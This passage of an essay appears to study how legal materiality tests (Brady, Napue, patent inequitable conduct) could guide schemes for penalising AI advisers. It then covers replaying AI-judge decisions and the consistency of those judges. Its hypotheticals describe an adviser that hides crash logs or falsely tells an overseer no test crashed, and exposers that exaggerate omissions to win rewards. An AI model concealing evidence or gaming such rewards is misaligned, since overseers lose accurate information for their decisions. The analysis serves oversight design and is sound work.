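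Judges also make the opposite mistake of not considering the withheld evidence at all. Garrett and Gershowitz (2026), in *The Brady Materiality Standard*, studied 103 rulings from 2015 to 2019 in which American courts found that prosecutors had withheld favourable evidence but that it was not material. They distinguish "evidence-based" reasoning, about what the withheld evidence would have added, from "guilt-based" reasoning, about how guilty the defendant looks on the evidence the jury heard. They consider guilt-based reasoning improper on its own. Courts used only evidence-based reasoning in 55 cases, both kinds in 38 and only guilt-based reasoning in 7.

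One of the seven was a Pennsylvania double murder in which the main evidence was a confession by a woman with cognitive impairments. Police files that the defence never saw supported her earlier statement that someone else had committed one of the killings. The federal judge noted that confessions are powerful evidence and ruled against her without discussing the files. But the files bore directly on whether the confession was true, so the judge could not know how strong the confession was without considering them. The Maryland court in *Klein* also relied heavily on the strength of the remaining evidence, but only after setting aside Carter's testimony.

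In 79 of the 103 cases, the withheld evidence only discredited a witness, whereas more than half of the successful claims involved evidence of innocence. Garrett and Gershowitz suspect that judges undervalue discrediting evidence, and cite experiments in which jurors gave it great weight. Part of the explanation may be that such evidence can have only a limited effect. In one case, prosecutors hid a witness's pending criminal charges from a jury that already knew about his 20 convictions. Garrett and Gershowitz found most of the rulings reasonable, though they relied only on the judges' accounts and warn that their sample is not random.

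### When the prosecutor knows that testimony is false

*Brady* applies regardless of good or bad faith, but the standard changes if prosecutors knowingly use false testimony or leave it uncorrected. This rule comes from *Napue v. Illinois* (1959), and its most prominent recent use is the Supreme Court's decision in *Glossip v. Oklahoma* (2025). In 1997 Justin Sneed beat a hotel owner to death. He avoided a death sentence by testifying that Richard Glossip, the hotel's manager, had offered him money for the killing. Nothing else connected Glossip directly to the murder, and the jury sentenced Glossip to death.

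At trial, Sneed denied having seen a psychiatrist and said he had received lithium after asking for cold medicine, but a jail psychiatrist had prescribed it for bipolar disorder. Nearly twenty years later, the state released boxes of documents that included the prosecutor's notes from a pretrial conversation with Sneed. The notes mentioned "lithium" and a "Dr. Trumpet"; the jail's psychiatrist was a Dr. Trombka. Oklahoma's attorney general conceded that the prosecutor had known the testimony was false.

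Under *Napue*, a defendant gets a new trial if there is any reasonable likelihood that the false testimony *could* have affected the jury. The state must ordinarily prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the testimony was harmless. Oklahoma's highest criminal court had refused to order a new trial because the defence knew, or should have known, that Sneed, the main witness, was taking lithium. The Supreme Court ordered one, saying that Sneed had lied about why he was taking the drug and that the state was responsible for correcting the lie. If the prosecutor had corrected him, the jury would have learned that Sneed was willing to lie under oath.

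In *United States v. Agurs* (1976), the justices compared several ways a defendant might come to lack favourable evidence. Under *Agurs*, *Bagley* and *Napue*, the same evidence has to meet a stricter or looser standard depending on what the government did.

| Why the jury lacked the evidence | What justifies a new trial | Who has to prove it |
|---|---|---|
| It came to light later from a neutral source | It would probably have led to an acquittal | The defendant |
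| The prosecution had it and didn't disclose it | A reasonable probability of a different result | The defendant |
| The prosecution knew that testimony was false and let it stand | Any reasonable likelihood that the falsehood could have affected the jury | The state, which must ordinarily prove that it was harmless |

In *Agurs*, the Court suggested that the test might be more lenient toward defendants when prosecutors ignored a specific request for evidence than when they failed to volunteer it. *Bagley* later applied one test to both situations, although the government had said that a separate standard would be reasonable.

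A scheme for AI advisers could copy the general idea by lowering the bar for a penalty and shifting the burden of proof to the adviser when the adviser is at fault. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that the crash log would have changed the overseer's decision. If the adviser misread the log and left it out, 10% is probably too low for a penalty. If the adviser knew a test had crashed but told the overseer that none had, the scheme could penalise the adviser unless the adviser showed that the chance was below, say, 5%. Shifting the burden matters most when nobody can estimate the chance, because an adviser who lied is then penalised.

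*Agurs* treats false testimony more severely because the prosecutor has misbehaved and, more importantly in the Court's view, because known falsehoods corrupt the process a trial relies on to find the truth. Both reasons support a larger penalty for the adviser but not a larger reward for the exposer. If the reward also rose with the rival's guilt, the exposer would gain by exaggerating that guilt as well as the importance of the evidence. Guilt may also be hard to prove, because records can show that an adviser opened a file but not that it understood it. In *Glossip* the prosecutor's own notes and the state's confession supplied that proof, and few exposers will have evidence as good.

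### Judging one's own evidence in advance

Courts apply the *Bagley* test to a completed trial, but prosecutors have to apply it beforehand. Like Lord Mustill's insurance buyers, they must predict someone else's decision, and they must judge how much their opponent's best evidence would have mattered. As Garrett and Gershowitz recount, the legal scholar John Douglass found it curious that prosecutors must disclose before trial a category of evidence that nobody can define until afterwards. In his *Bagley* dissent, Justice Thurgood Marshall objected that the test invites a prosecutor "to gamble, to play the odds".

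*Brady* claims have a reasonable chance of success. Garrett, Gershowitz and Teitcher, in *The Brady Database*, examined more than 800 claims over five years and found that courts upheld 10% of them. Successful defendants waited an average of ten years, and courts almost never referred prosecutors for professional discipline. The 10% figure alone doesn't show that the standard is too strict, since some claims are frivolous and many fail because the prosecution didn't hide anything.

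A prosecutor's risk in hiding favourable evidence is better measured by how often defendants win once a court agrees that it was withheld. In the same database, 81 such claims succeeded and 103 failed only because the evidence was not material, so the defendant won 44% of the time. The rate was much lower in a different set of cases reported by the NACDL, an association of American criminal defence lawyers. The prosecution won 188 of 210 decisions about favourable information that it had disclosed late or never, so the defendant won about 10% of the time. Part of the gap may be due to the late disclosures, which usually do less harm. Nobody knows how often hidden evidence comes to light. If it came to light a third of the time, a prosecutor who hid favourable evidence would have about a 15% chance of losing the conviction on the first set of figures, and less than 4% on the second.

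The test also gives little reason to fix honest mistakes. In one drug case, local police had paid a witness $400 without telling the federal prosecutors. The court ruled the payments immaterial because five other witnesses had described buying from the defendant, selling to him or dealing with him, and he had admitted dealing drugs. Garrett and Gershowitz agree with the ruling but point out that the police faced no consequences and had no incentive to report such payments next time.

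In *Kyles*, Louisiana argued for more leeway because prediction is difficult. The Supreme Court replied that prosecutors would have to use judgment under any rule, because even whether evidence is favourable depends on the rest of the case. A prosecutor worried about getting too close to the line can disclose the evidence. That is good advice for prosecutors who want to obey the rule, but it doesn't address Marshall's concern that some will withhold evidence because they want to win.

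The main argument for keeping a demanding standard is that verdicts should be final. *Bagley* warns that treating every undisclosed piece of favourable evidence as an error would undermine finality and put an impossible burden on prosecutors. A retrial is expensive, and after ten years witnesses may have died or forgotten what they saw. This argument is much weaker against paying an exposer. A *Brady* claim usually ends with either a new trial or nothing, so a judge who thinks the evidence mattered a little has no suitable remedy. An AI scheme can leave the software in place and still pay a small reward or charge a small penalty.

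The American Bar Association's ethics rule for prosecutors, Model Rule 3.8(d), as the Court quoted it in *Kyles*, requires timely disclosure of all evidence they know of that tends to negate guilt or mitigate the offence. It has no materiality threshold, so prosecutors don't have to predict what a jury would do. Combined with *Brady*, the rule gives much the same division as English insurance law, with a broad duty beforehand and a narrower test for undoing the result. But a broad duty does little if nobody enforces it, and disciplinary referrals are rare, which suggests that this one often goes unenforced. A fixed list of required disclosures for AI advisers would be easier to enforce, since a program can compare an adviser's files with what it handed over and apply a small penalty for each missing item.

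### Strong cases

Reviewing the whole record makes it hard for an exposer to earn a reward by exaggerating the relevance of omitted evidence when the original decision was well supported. Someone who calls the laptop report decisive has to explain the hair, the missing pistol and the tape. The judge can see that the report doesn't affect that evidence without knowing anything about forensic computing. Garrett and Gershowitz found that few of the 103 cases they studied were close, and they doubt that a lower threshold or a shifted burden of proof would have changed many of the results.

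Like the outcome-change test, this kind of review protects a party that hides evidence when the rest of its case is strong. In 21 of the 103 cases, judges described the evidence against the defendant in terms such as "overwhelming" or a "mountain". A prosecutor who expects a judge to write that can withhold a witness's plea deal at little risk. The record may also look strong partly because evidence was withheld. In *Kyles*, the Court observed that the state's case looked much stronger, and the defence's much weaker, than it would have with all the facts. Weighing the suppressed items together corrects for this, but only for the items that someone has found.

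Looking at many cases at once is more promising. After misconduct at Massachusetts drug laboratories had affected tens of thousands of cases, the state's highest court stopped requiring each defendant to prove that the misconduct had tainted his own case. Garrett and Gershowitz suggest that judges could also look for patterns of concealment, even when the concealment is immaterial in each case. An AI adviser with hundreds of cases would leave a clear pattern. Suppose it wins approval for 200 software changes that each appear to have a 0.01 probability of being faulty, and each time it omits a log with a likelihood ratio of 15 in favor of a fault. With the log included, the probability is 0.13, which is still low enough to approve the change, so no single omission is material under an outcome test. But the overseer would expect two faulty changes among the 200 and get about 26.

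## How a stricter test changed accusations of withholding in patent cases

In American patent cases, the party alleging an omission is usually a commercial rival that profits if the allegation succeeds. Patent law is therefore a closer analogy than securities or criminal law to an adviser rewarded for exposing what a rival left out.

An inventor who wants a patent has to convince an examiner at the patent office that the invention is new and not obvious. The examiner compares it with the *prior art*, meaning earlier inventions and publications in the field. Nobody argues the other side, so the applicant has a duty to disclose any material prior art it knows about. If the patent's owner later sues a company for infringement, the company can argue that the applicant deceived the patent office by withholding something, a defence called *inequitable conduct*. If the defence succeeds, the owner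 can't enforce any part of the patent against anyone.

The defence grew out of three Supreme Court cases about outright fraud. In one of them, *Hazel-Atlas* (1944), a company's attorneys wrote an article praising its invention, paid a well-known expert who had signed it as his own, and used it to win over a reluctant patent office. Lower courts later extended the defence to cases in which applicants had merely failed to mention something.

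### Important to a reasonable examiner

From 1977, the patent office's Rule 56 treated information as material if a reasonable examiner was substantially likely to consider it important in deciding on the application. The Supreme Court had set almost the same standard for shareholders a year earlier in *TSC*. The federal appeals court for patent cases adopted the patent office's standard and sometimes accepted negligence as proof of intent to deceive. It also used a sliding scale, on which strong evidence of importance could make up for weak evidence of intent, and vice versa.

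The majority opinion in the Federal Circuit's *Therasense, Inc. v. Becton, Dickinson and Company* (2011), the decision that ended this regime, describes how an accuser could benefit without winning. An accusation let the accuser demand documents about what the patent owner did before applying for the patent. It also barred the attorney who had obtained the patent from representing the owner in the case, and it made the owner look dishonest. A scheme for AI advisers could repeat this mistake if alleging an omission lets an adviser search its rival's files or makes the overseer trust the rival less. The adviser would then benefit from the allegation even when the overseer refuses the reward.

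Applicants protected themselves by disclosing nearly everything. The court mentions one who submitted 900 references without indicating which ones mattered. Suppose a patent is worth $10 million, and leaving out a marginal reference carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing it. The omission costs $1,000 on average, while adding the reference might cost $50. The applicant adds it, then reasons the same way about the next one. The examiner has to read them all, but the applicant has no reason to consider the examiner's time. A long list also helps an applicant with something to hide, because the examiner may overlook the damaging reference among the others.

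The Supreme Court had chosen its wording in *TSC* to prevent this kind of excessive disclosure, but the same wording failed to prevent it in patent law, probably because the penalty was so large. The Federal Circuit quotes a description of the defence as the "atomic bomb" of patent law. Deceit about a single claim (one numbered statement of what the patent covers) makes the whole patent unenforceable, and related patents can become unenforceable too. With a penalty that severe, applicants have reason to disclose even a reference with a tiny chance of counting as important.

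The patent office introduced fees for long reference lists in 2025. The fees make applicants pay for some of the examiner's reading, but they are the same whether a reference is crucial or useless.

### The optional membrane

*Therasense* concerned disposable strips for testing blood sugar. Abbott wanted a patent on a strip that worked on whole blood without a protective membrane. The examiner repeatedly rejected the application because an earlier Abbott patent described a membrane as used "optionally, but preferably when being used on live blood". Abbott's research director then swore that a skilled reader would not have taken this to mean that the membrane was optional, and the office granted the patent. Abbott didn't tell the American examiner what it had said to the European Patent Office a few years earlier. When defending the European version of the older patent, it had said that the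 same wording was "unequivocally clear" and the membrane was optional.

The trial judge held the new patent unenforceable because of that omission. He reasoned that the examiner had the older patent and could discount an attorney's spin on it, but depended completely on Abbott for evidence on both sides once the argument moved to how experts understood the sentence. Judge O'Malley quotes this reasoning with approval in her separate opinion in *Therasense, Inc. v. Becton, Dickinson and Co*. Similarly, a software overseer can check an adviser's optimistic reading of a log it has, but it can't allow for a second engineer's contrary opinion if it doesn't know the opinion exists.

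The appeals court set aside the ruling on the omission and told the trial judge to reconsider it under new rules. Six of the eleven judges adopted the outcome-change test, under which withheld prior art is material only if the patent office would have refused a claim had it known about the art. Judges must apply the office's own standards, which require only that a claim is more likely than not unpatentable. Withheld prior art can therefore be material even if it doesn't meet the higher standard of proof a court needs to declare a patent invalid.

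The accuser must separately prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the applicant knew of the reference, knew it was material and deliberately withheld it in order to deceive. Judges may infer intent to deceive from circumstantial evidence only if it is the single most reasonable explanation, and they may not infer it from the reference's materiality alone. In 1988 the court had raised the standard for intent without changing the one for materiality. According to the majority, this had reduced neither the accusations nor the over-disclosure.

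The majority made an exception for "affirmative egregious misconduct", such as filing an unmistakably false affidavit. This counts as material whether or not it changed the result, partly because people seldom go to great lengths to tell a lie they think won't matter. Staying silent about prior art doesn't qualify. An AI scheme that copied this rule would treat a forged test report as material automatically, but a missing crash log would be material only if its absence changed the decision.

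### How common were the accusations?

The Federal Circuit justified the change partly by citing an estimate that 80% of infringement cases included an accusation of inequitable conduct. In *Recalibrating Our Empirical Understanding of Inequitable Conduct*, Rantanen (2013) traced the figure to a 1988 position paper that a committee of patent lawyers had written without including any data. The court also cited a 2009 study by Christian Mammen, who found that the share of patent cases with such accusations rose from 4% in 2000 to 40% in 2008.

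For each year, Mammen counted the filings in the legal database Westlaw that contained both "inequitable conduct" and "patent", and divided that count by the number of patent cases filed. But Westlaw held far more filings from 2008 than from 2000, so almost any word would have seemed to become more common. When Rantanen searched the same database for "chicken", he got 285 results for 2000 and 1,610 for 2008. A single case can also produce many filings, because each company that the patent owner sues submits its own answer and may revise it later. In a sample of 93 cases, the median was four answers per case. IPWatchdog's *A Call to Reform Inequitable Conduct This Year* (2009) had plotted the same kind of ratio and acknowledged that thinner coverage of the early years could make the growth look steeper than it was.

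Rantanen repeated the Westlaw search but divided the number of results by the number of patent answers in the database. He then used another database, Lex Machina, to count cases instead of documents.

| Year | Mammen's rate | Share of patent answers with the term (Westlaw) | Cases with an answer (Lex Machina) | Of those, cases with the term | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 4% | 17% | 233 | 60 | 26% |
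| 2004 | 25% | 16% | 1,421 | 455 | 32% |
| 2008 | 40% | 30% | 2,093 | 863 | 41% |
| 2009 | – | 26% | 2,000 | 742 | 37% |
| 2010 | – | 25% | 2,094 | 741 | 35% |
| 2011 | – | 20% | 2,453 | 706 | 29% |
| 2012 | – | 16% | 3,277 | 698 | 21% |

By these counts, accusations became more common up to 2008, but the increase was far less than tenfold. Mammen's figure for 2008 was about right only because his two errors cancelled out. Researchers at Lex Machina found accusations in 22% of all infringement cases from 2005 to May 2010. Their figure is lower than the others because it includes cases with no answer on file. All of these counts are far below 80%.

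In *The Exergen and Therasense effects*, Swanson did his own count and calls both studies behind the court's decision "deeply flawed". He agrees the court was right to restrict the defence, but concludes that it went too far in *Therasense*. In his view, the decision was probably unnecessary for suppressing baseless accusations and made genuine ones too hard to prove.

### Why the accusations fell

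Swanson argues in part that the court had already tightened the rules in *Exergen v. Wal-Mart* (2009). That decision requires an accuser to state at the outset "the specific who, what, when, where, and how" of the omission, along with facts from which a judge could reasonably infer the necessary state of mind. Before then, some companies had just named inequitable conduct in a one-sentence list of defences. Rantanen found several of these claims and called them "token" claims. They took almost no effort to write, and a judge who applied *Exergen* would throw them out.

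The numbers in the table fit this explanation better than *Therasense*. The number of cases with an accusation fell by 121 in 2009, the year of *Exergen*, and by only 44 over the next three years. The percentage kept falling mainly because the number of cases with answers rose by more than half between 2010 and 2012. If there had been as many cases with answers in 2012 as in 2008, the 698 with an accusation would have been 33% of them instead of 21%. Either the database was covering more cases or patent owners were filing more suits. If the additional suits were of a different kind, the percentage could have dropped without any company becoming more reluctant to accuse.

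Rantanen is also cautious about causes, suggesting that the defence may have been a fad, that the economy may have played a part, or that the whole pattern may be chance. To support chance, he points out that a straight line fitted to the years 2000 to 2012 shows no significant trend. This is weak evidence, because a rise followed by a similar fall would also produce a flat line.

Even if the stricter rules caused the whole decline, the missing accusations weren't necessarily false. Suppose that companies used to make 100 accusations a year, 20 of them true, and a new rule cuts the total to 50. Those 50 might include all 20 true accusations or only five, and we couldn't tell which from the total. There is some reason to fear the second result, because evidence of intent tends to be in the patent owner's files, and an accuser now needs some of that evidence before a court will give it access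 to those files. Companies will drop true accusations they can't support as readily as false ones.

Court rulings don't show how many of the accusations were true. Trial judges decided the merits of only about 25 to 35 accusations a year, and the appeals court found inequitable conduct about 2.5 times a year between 1983 and 2010. Rantanen notes that the worst cases may never reach a ruling, because a patent owner who has been caught has a strong incentive to settle quietly.

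### Proving intent after *Therasense*

The new rules did not eliminate the defence. A commentator on the patent law blog Patently-O estimated that it got past the pleading stage in maybe 25% of the cases that raised it, but called this "a casual observation, not empirical research". A list of decisions kept by the law firm Klarquist includes one from 2014 in which the appeals court upheld a finding of inequitable conduct. The applicant had told the patent office about an earlier system but held back its owner's manual and photographs, which showed the feature that was supposed to be new. A rule that only required the applicant to mention the system would not have caught this omission.

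Proving intent became the main obstacle to accusations of withholding. In a 2012 case, the trial judge thought an applicant's explanation for its silence "strained credibility" but still found no intent to deceive, and the appeals court agreed. In 2013, a Texas judge reluctantly ruled for a patent owner that had withheld prior art. He considered the prior art material but found insufficient evidence of deceit.

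In *Regeneron v. Merus* (2017), however, a divided panel of the appeals court allowed an easier way to prove intent to deceive. The trial judge had found that four withheld references would each have blocked Regeneron's patent. According to Avery, Kempf and Liang (2018), in *The Return of the Plague*, she inferred that the company had meant to deceive the patent office, mostly from its misconduct in the lawsuit years later. They warn that this could encourage a new wave of accusations. An owner who obstructs a lawsuit may have something to hide but may also just be fighting hard, and a rival that can provoke a fight benefits when the two are confused. An AI scheme that drew the same inference would have to prevent the exposer from provoking the obstruction, for instance by overwhelming the accused adviser with demands for files.

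### The case for a lower bar

Judge Bryson, writing for four of the eleven judges in *Therasense*, agreed that accusers should have to prove intent separately, but he wanted to keep the patent office's definition of materiality. That definition, in the 1992 version of Rule 56, covers information that adds to what the examiner already has and either would make a convincing case against the patent before the applicant replies or contradicts a position the applicant has taken. Abbott's statements to the European patent office would count because they contradicted what it told the American examiner.

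The majority objected that the rule could condemn an applicant for omitting something that an examiner would have dismissed after hearing the applicant's reply. It added that when an applicant argues its invention isn't obvious, almost any evidence about obviousness might contradict that argument. These are fair criticisms of using the rule to destroy a patent. But the part about contradictions has an advantage as a disclosure duty for AI advisers, because an adviser can check its files against what it has told the overseer without predicting the overseer's decision.

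Bryson's main argument is about incentives. Take an applicant that is considering whether to hide a reference which has a 40% chance of blocking a patent worth 100. Disclosing it leaves the applicant with 60 on average. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that someone later exposes the omission and proves intent. Under the outcome-change test, the applicant loses the patent only if the reference would also have blocked it, so hiding is worth

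$$100 \times (1 - 0.5 \times 0.4) = 80.$$

Under the importance test, an applicant loses the patent for every proven omission, and hiding is worth only 50. More generally, if losing the patent is the only penalty, applicants do better by hiding under the outcome-change test unless exposure is certain. Under the importance test, they do better by disclosing whenever the chance of exposure is greater than the chance that the reference would have blocked the patent.

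Bryson concluded that an applicant who conceals something runs "essentially no marginal added risk". That is too strong, because an owner found to have committed inequitable conduct can lose its other claims and related patents as well, whereas it might have lost one claim by disclosing the reference. In the example, disclosure would be the better choice even under the outcome-change test if the applicant stood to lose more than 200 in total. But if the chance of exposure is 5%, the loss would have to exceed 2,000, and hiding would be worth 95 under the importance test. At that chance of exposure, neither test deters an applicant who can lose only the patent. The choice between the tests matters more where rivals can find most omissions, as they might if an AI scheme kept every adviser's files.

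The patent office supported Bryson's position, even though it had to read the long lists. It believed strict proof of intent would largely solve over-disclosure. The majority replied that the 1988 attempt to require such proof had already failed, while Bryson thought courts had not applied it consistently. The office also told the court that it couldn't realistically punish applicants itself, because it rarely learns of a violation within the five years it has to bring charges and has no investigators. Without rivals who can bring a case, there would be almost no enforcement.

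To control baseless accusations, Bryson preferred the pleading rule from *Exergen* and sanctions for claims without factual or legal support. O'Malley also wanted to change the remedy, so that judges could strike down only some of a patent's claims or just dismiss the lawsuit. She argued that this would weaken the incentive to use the defence as a tactic. It should also reduce over-disclosure. If leaving out a marginal reference carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $10 million, the average loss is $1,000, far more than the $50 it costs to include the reference. If the applicant risks only $100,000, the average loss falls to $10, and leaving the reference out becomes the less expensive choice. Johnson (2017), in *The Case for Eliminating Patent Law's Inequitable Conduct Defense*, argues for abolishing the defence.

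## Running the decision again with and without the evidence

The judges in *Therasense* could only reason about what a patent examiner would have done with a withheld reference, because an examiner or a juror can't forget a case and decide it from scratch. An AI judge can come very close to this with a *replay*, which runs the decision again on fresh copies of the judge, with and without the omitted evidence. The outcome-change test can then use the judge's actual decisions.

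A replay needs the same judge, which may no longer exist. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, planned to compare two versions of Google's Gemini Pro as judges, but the cloud platform withdrew the older one during the study. A scheme that might replay a decision a year later should therefore keep its own copy of the model. If the overseer is human, the best available substitute is a model of that person, which may be wrong.

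### The procedure

For the crash log, a replay could go like this:

1. The scheme restores the record as it stood at the decision, including the judge's instructions, the stakes, the options and both advisers' arguments. It removes any mention that someone hid a log, following Justice Scalia's reasoning in *Kungys*.
2. Someone with no stake in the reward restates the log in neutral words, such as "test 212 crashed once in the changed code", and drops the exposer's argument about its importance.
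3. The scheme prepares two versions of the record, one with the restated log and one with a log of the same length that has no bearing on the change.
4. It shuffles the order of the evidence for every run.
5. It runs each version many times, with a fresh copy of the judge each time.
6. It compares how often the judge approves the change in the two versions.

Good evidence supports the neutral wording. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) asked AI judges which of two answers was better, then changed details that shouldn't matter and asked again. They tested seven ordinary language models and eight *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each option without writing any text. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Tone also swayed the five language models from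 2026, all of which marked down the better answer when it was padded. An exposer who chooses how to word a log can therefore affect the decision without misstating a fact.

The irrelevant log in the other version is a placebo. Lukassen and colleagues found that merely adding a sentence that identified one of the assistants as a software engineer changed about 4 in 100 of a typical decision model's verdicts, beyond the changes expected by chance. Without a placebo, someone running the replay would mistake the effect of adding any log for the effect of the crash log's contents.

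The choice between neutral wordings can still affect the verdict. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) tried two sets of instructions with the same meaning and found that the judge's majority verdict changed in 25% of the cases tested. It would be safer to write several neutral restatements of the log and spread the runs among them. The judge should also explain its reasoning before giving a verdict, even if asking for the verdict alone is cheaper. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges became less consistent when they had to answer without explaining their reasoning first.

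A harder problem is that disclosing the log at the start would have changed the rest of the debate. The adviser might have answered it with a clean rerun of the same test, for example. Repeating the entire debate would account for this, but it would also bring back the exposer's rhetoric and add the advisers' variability to the judge's. A reasonable compromise is to let the accused adviser add any evidence it would have used in reply, restated in the same neutral way.

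### How many runs it takes

Suppose the judge approves the change in 90% of runs without the log and 80% with it. Running each version once would tell us very little, because the two runs would disagree 26% of the time, while two runs without the log would disagree 18% of the time. Lukassen and colleagues subtract the second rate from the first and call the difference the excess, which here is 8 percentage points.

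To detect the fall reliably, the scheme has to choose two error rates. The usual choices are 5% significance, which means a false alarm one time in twenty when the log makes no difference, and 80% power, which means finding a real effect of this size four times in five. The number of runs per version is then about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.2)}{(0.9 - 0.8)^2} \approx 200.$$

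Detecting a fall from 90% to 50% would take fewer than 20 runs per version, but detecting a fall from 90% to 85% would take nearly 700, because the number of runs grows with the square of the precision required.

The 400 runs may be affordable. At the prices Lukassen and colleagues paid for judging pairs of short answers, they would cost between 12 cents and 3 dollars, depending on which of the 2026 language models did the judging. A record with forty thousand lines of test output would cost far more. Testing many logs also produces false alarms. If an exposer submits a hundred worthless logs, about five will show a significant effect by chance, and two or three of those effects will be in the direction the exposer wants.

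Yagubyan gives a much smaller number. In his data, 11 runs were enough for a majority vote to match the verdict of 50 runs with 95% probability. But this is the number needed to find which option the judge usually picks. In the example, the judge usually approves the change with or without the log, so a majority of 11 would nearly always approve it and the log would count as immaterial. The right comparison depends on how the original decision was made. If the overseer took a majority of 11 runs, the log would almost never have mattered, but if it ran once, hiding the log halved the chance of a rejection, from 20% to 10%.

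Typed decision models might need far fewer runs. When Lukassen and colleagues sent a typical one the same prompt again, its probability moved by 0.003 on average, so a handful of runs would reveal a shift from 0.90 to 0.80. But these probabilities may be inaccurate. On one set of questions, one model gave its answers an average probability of 90% but was right 67% of the time.

### How steady AI judges are

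Some AI judges are much more consistent than others, even with settings that should make them repeatable. Ayyagari fixed the versions of four judges, set the temperature (which controls how randomly a model chooses its words) to zero, and ran every comparison ten times. On one standard benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%. He suspects causes such as rounding errors that depend on which other requests the servers are handling, but didn't isolate them. Lukassen and colleagues tested five 2026 language models, which repeated 91% to 98% of their verdicts on ordinary user questions.

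These averages understate how often verdicts change in close cases, which matter most for materiality. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Ayyagari's main judge, changed about 5% of its verdicts overall, but about 40% on items where its verdict changed at least once. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that whenever one decision model changed its verdict between runs, its average probability was within 0.1 of an even split. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) compared two nearly equal models and found that 21.2% of individual outcomes changed on an identical rerun. It suggests, but does not test, that this could cause problems for contracts that depend on single verdicts. A reward for exposing omissions would be such a contract, and exposers would look for close decisions.

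Sensitivity to order has fallen sharply in some recent models. Swapping two answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts beyond chance for the 2026 language models in the study by Lukassen and colleagues, compared with 37 and 21 for two older ones. All eight decision models were still biased by order. Other results are less encouraging:

- *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro was only 0.2 percentage points away from choosing each position half the time, but Qwen 3 8B was 19.2 points away.
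- *BayesJudge* (2026) looked at pairs of summaries for which the verdict depended on the order. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in just one.

Haiku 4.5 is thus the most consistent judge in one study and badly biased by order in another. The studies used different tasks, but both results could hold even on the same task, since a judge that always prefers the last thing it reads will give the same answer every time when the order is fixed. If a replay always added the crash log at the end of the record, such a judge could treat the log as important every time. Shuffling the order of the evidence for each run turns this bias into noise, which more runs can average out.

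In almost all of these studies, judges compared two answers to a question. A judge deciding whether to approve software based on a long record might be more or less consistent, so a scheme would have to measure its own judge's consistency by rerunning it on unchanged records.

### This judge's decision and a good decision

A replay can show that this judge's decision changes when it sees the log, but the scheme depends on whether a good decision would change. Suppose approvals fall from 90% to 80%. If the log has a likelihood ratio of 4, approval is worth −8.46 on the full evidence, so the fall improves the average result by 0.85. If the ratio is only 1.5, approval is still worth 1.43, and the fall worsens the average result by 0.14. The replay shows the same fall in both cases. It would also miss a log with a ratio of 4 if the judge didn't understand crash logs and approved 90% of the time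 whatever they contained.

If someone knows the ratio, the earlier arithmetic gives the answer without a replay. Replays are most useful for evidence that nobody can quantify, such as an engineer's doubtful comment in an email, but it's also hardest to check whether the judge reacted sensibly to such evidence.

Consistency helps somewhat with this. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges' verdicts agreed with the reference answers on only 47% to 51% of the pairs where swapping the order changed the verdict, compared with 60% to 69% of the other pairs. So a verdict that changes with the order deserves little trust, but verdicts that stayed the same were still wrong in about a third of cases.

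Adding judges from other companies is a natural next step. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that six leading models often contradicted one another about the same material, so a second judge can at least reveal that the first one's verdict is disputable. But agreement between judges is weaker evidence than it seems. Lukassen and colleagues found that the decision models and the 2026 language models tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95, so an unsuitable wording of the log could mislead a whole panel.

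A better check would use past software changes now known to be faulty or safe. The scheme could rerun a few hundred decisions about those changes, with and without logs of the same kind, and compare the payoffs. If seeing such logs made the judge's decisions worse on average, a fall in approvals would be a poor reason to pay an exposer. This check tests how the judge handles a type of evidence, so it would not catch a mistake about one unusual log.

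### Finding the files that mattered

If an adviser left out twenty files, testing each one with 200 runs would take 4,000 runs. Replaying every combination of the files would require more than a million versions of the record. Researchers study a similar problem in *context attribution*, which tries to identify which parts of the material given to a language model contributed to its response.

The simplest method removes one item at a time and measures how much less likely the original response becomes. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few model calls are needed to estimate this drop for every item at once, assuming the model's behaviour is suitably stable. A widely used alternative, ContextCite, removes random sets of items. According to *SelfCite* (2025), ContextCite records how probable the original response is after each removal and fits a simple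 model in which each item adds or subtracts a fixed amount. The fitting method favours solutions in which most items have no effect, so a small number of random removals can be enough.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes two ways to check such scores. The first is to remove the highest-scoring items and see whether the original response becomes much less likely. The second is to see whether the scores predict the effect of removing other combinations of items. Both check whether the scores describe the model correctly, but neither checks whether the model was right to rely on those items.

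*One Fact, Many Places* (2026) points out that removing one item at a time will miss the importance of a fact that appears twice if the answer survives the removal of either copy. It also found that ContextCite's rankings were only moderately stable when the number of random removals went from 64 to 128. For a materiality scheme, context attribution therefore seems better suited to choosing which files to replay in full than to setting rewards.

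### Logs that matter only together

Removing items one at a time also gives strange results when two pieces of evidence reinforce each other. For example, if two independent crash logs each have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, neither changes the decision alone. Together they have a ratio of 2.25 and raise the probability of a fault from 0.10 to 0.20, which makes rejection better by 2.

If we judge every action on the full evidence, we can credit the two logs in several ways. Crediting each log for what it would achieve alone gives it 0. Crediting each for what would be lost by removing it gives 2 per log, or 4 in total, because the overseer goes back to approving if either is missing. The *Shapley value*, a standard solution from game theory, is the average of what an item contributes when it is added, taken over every possible order. The first log added contributes 0 and the second contributes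 2, so each gets 1.

Now suppose that the second item is a copy of the first, and that the log has a ratio of 4. The errors reverse.

| Omitted items | Joint value | Each credited alone | Each credited for its removal | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent logs with a ratio of 1.5 | 2 | 0 + 0 | 2 + 2 | 1 + 1 |
| A log with a ratio of 4 and a copy of it | 8.46 | 8.46 + 8.46 | 0 + 0 | 4.23 + 4.23 |

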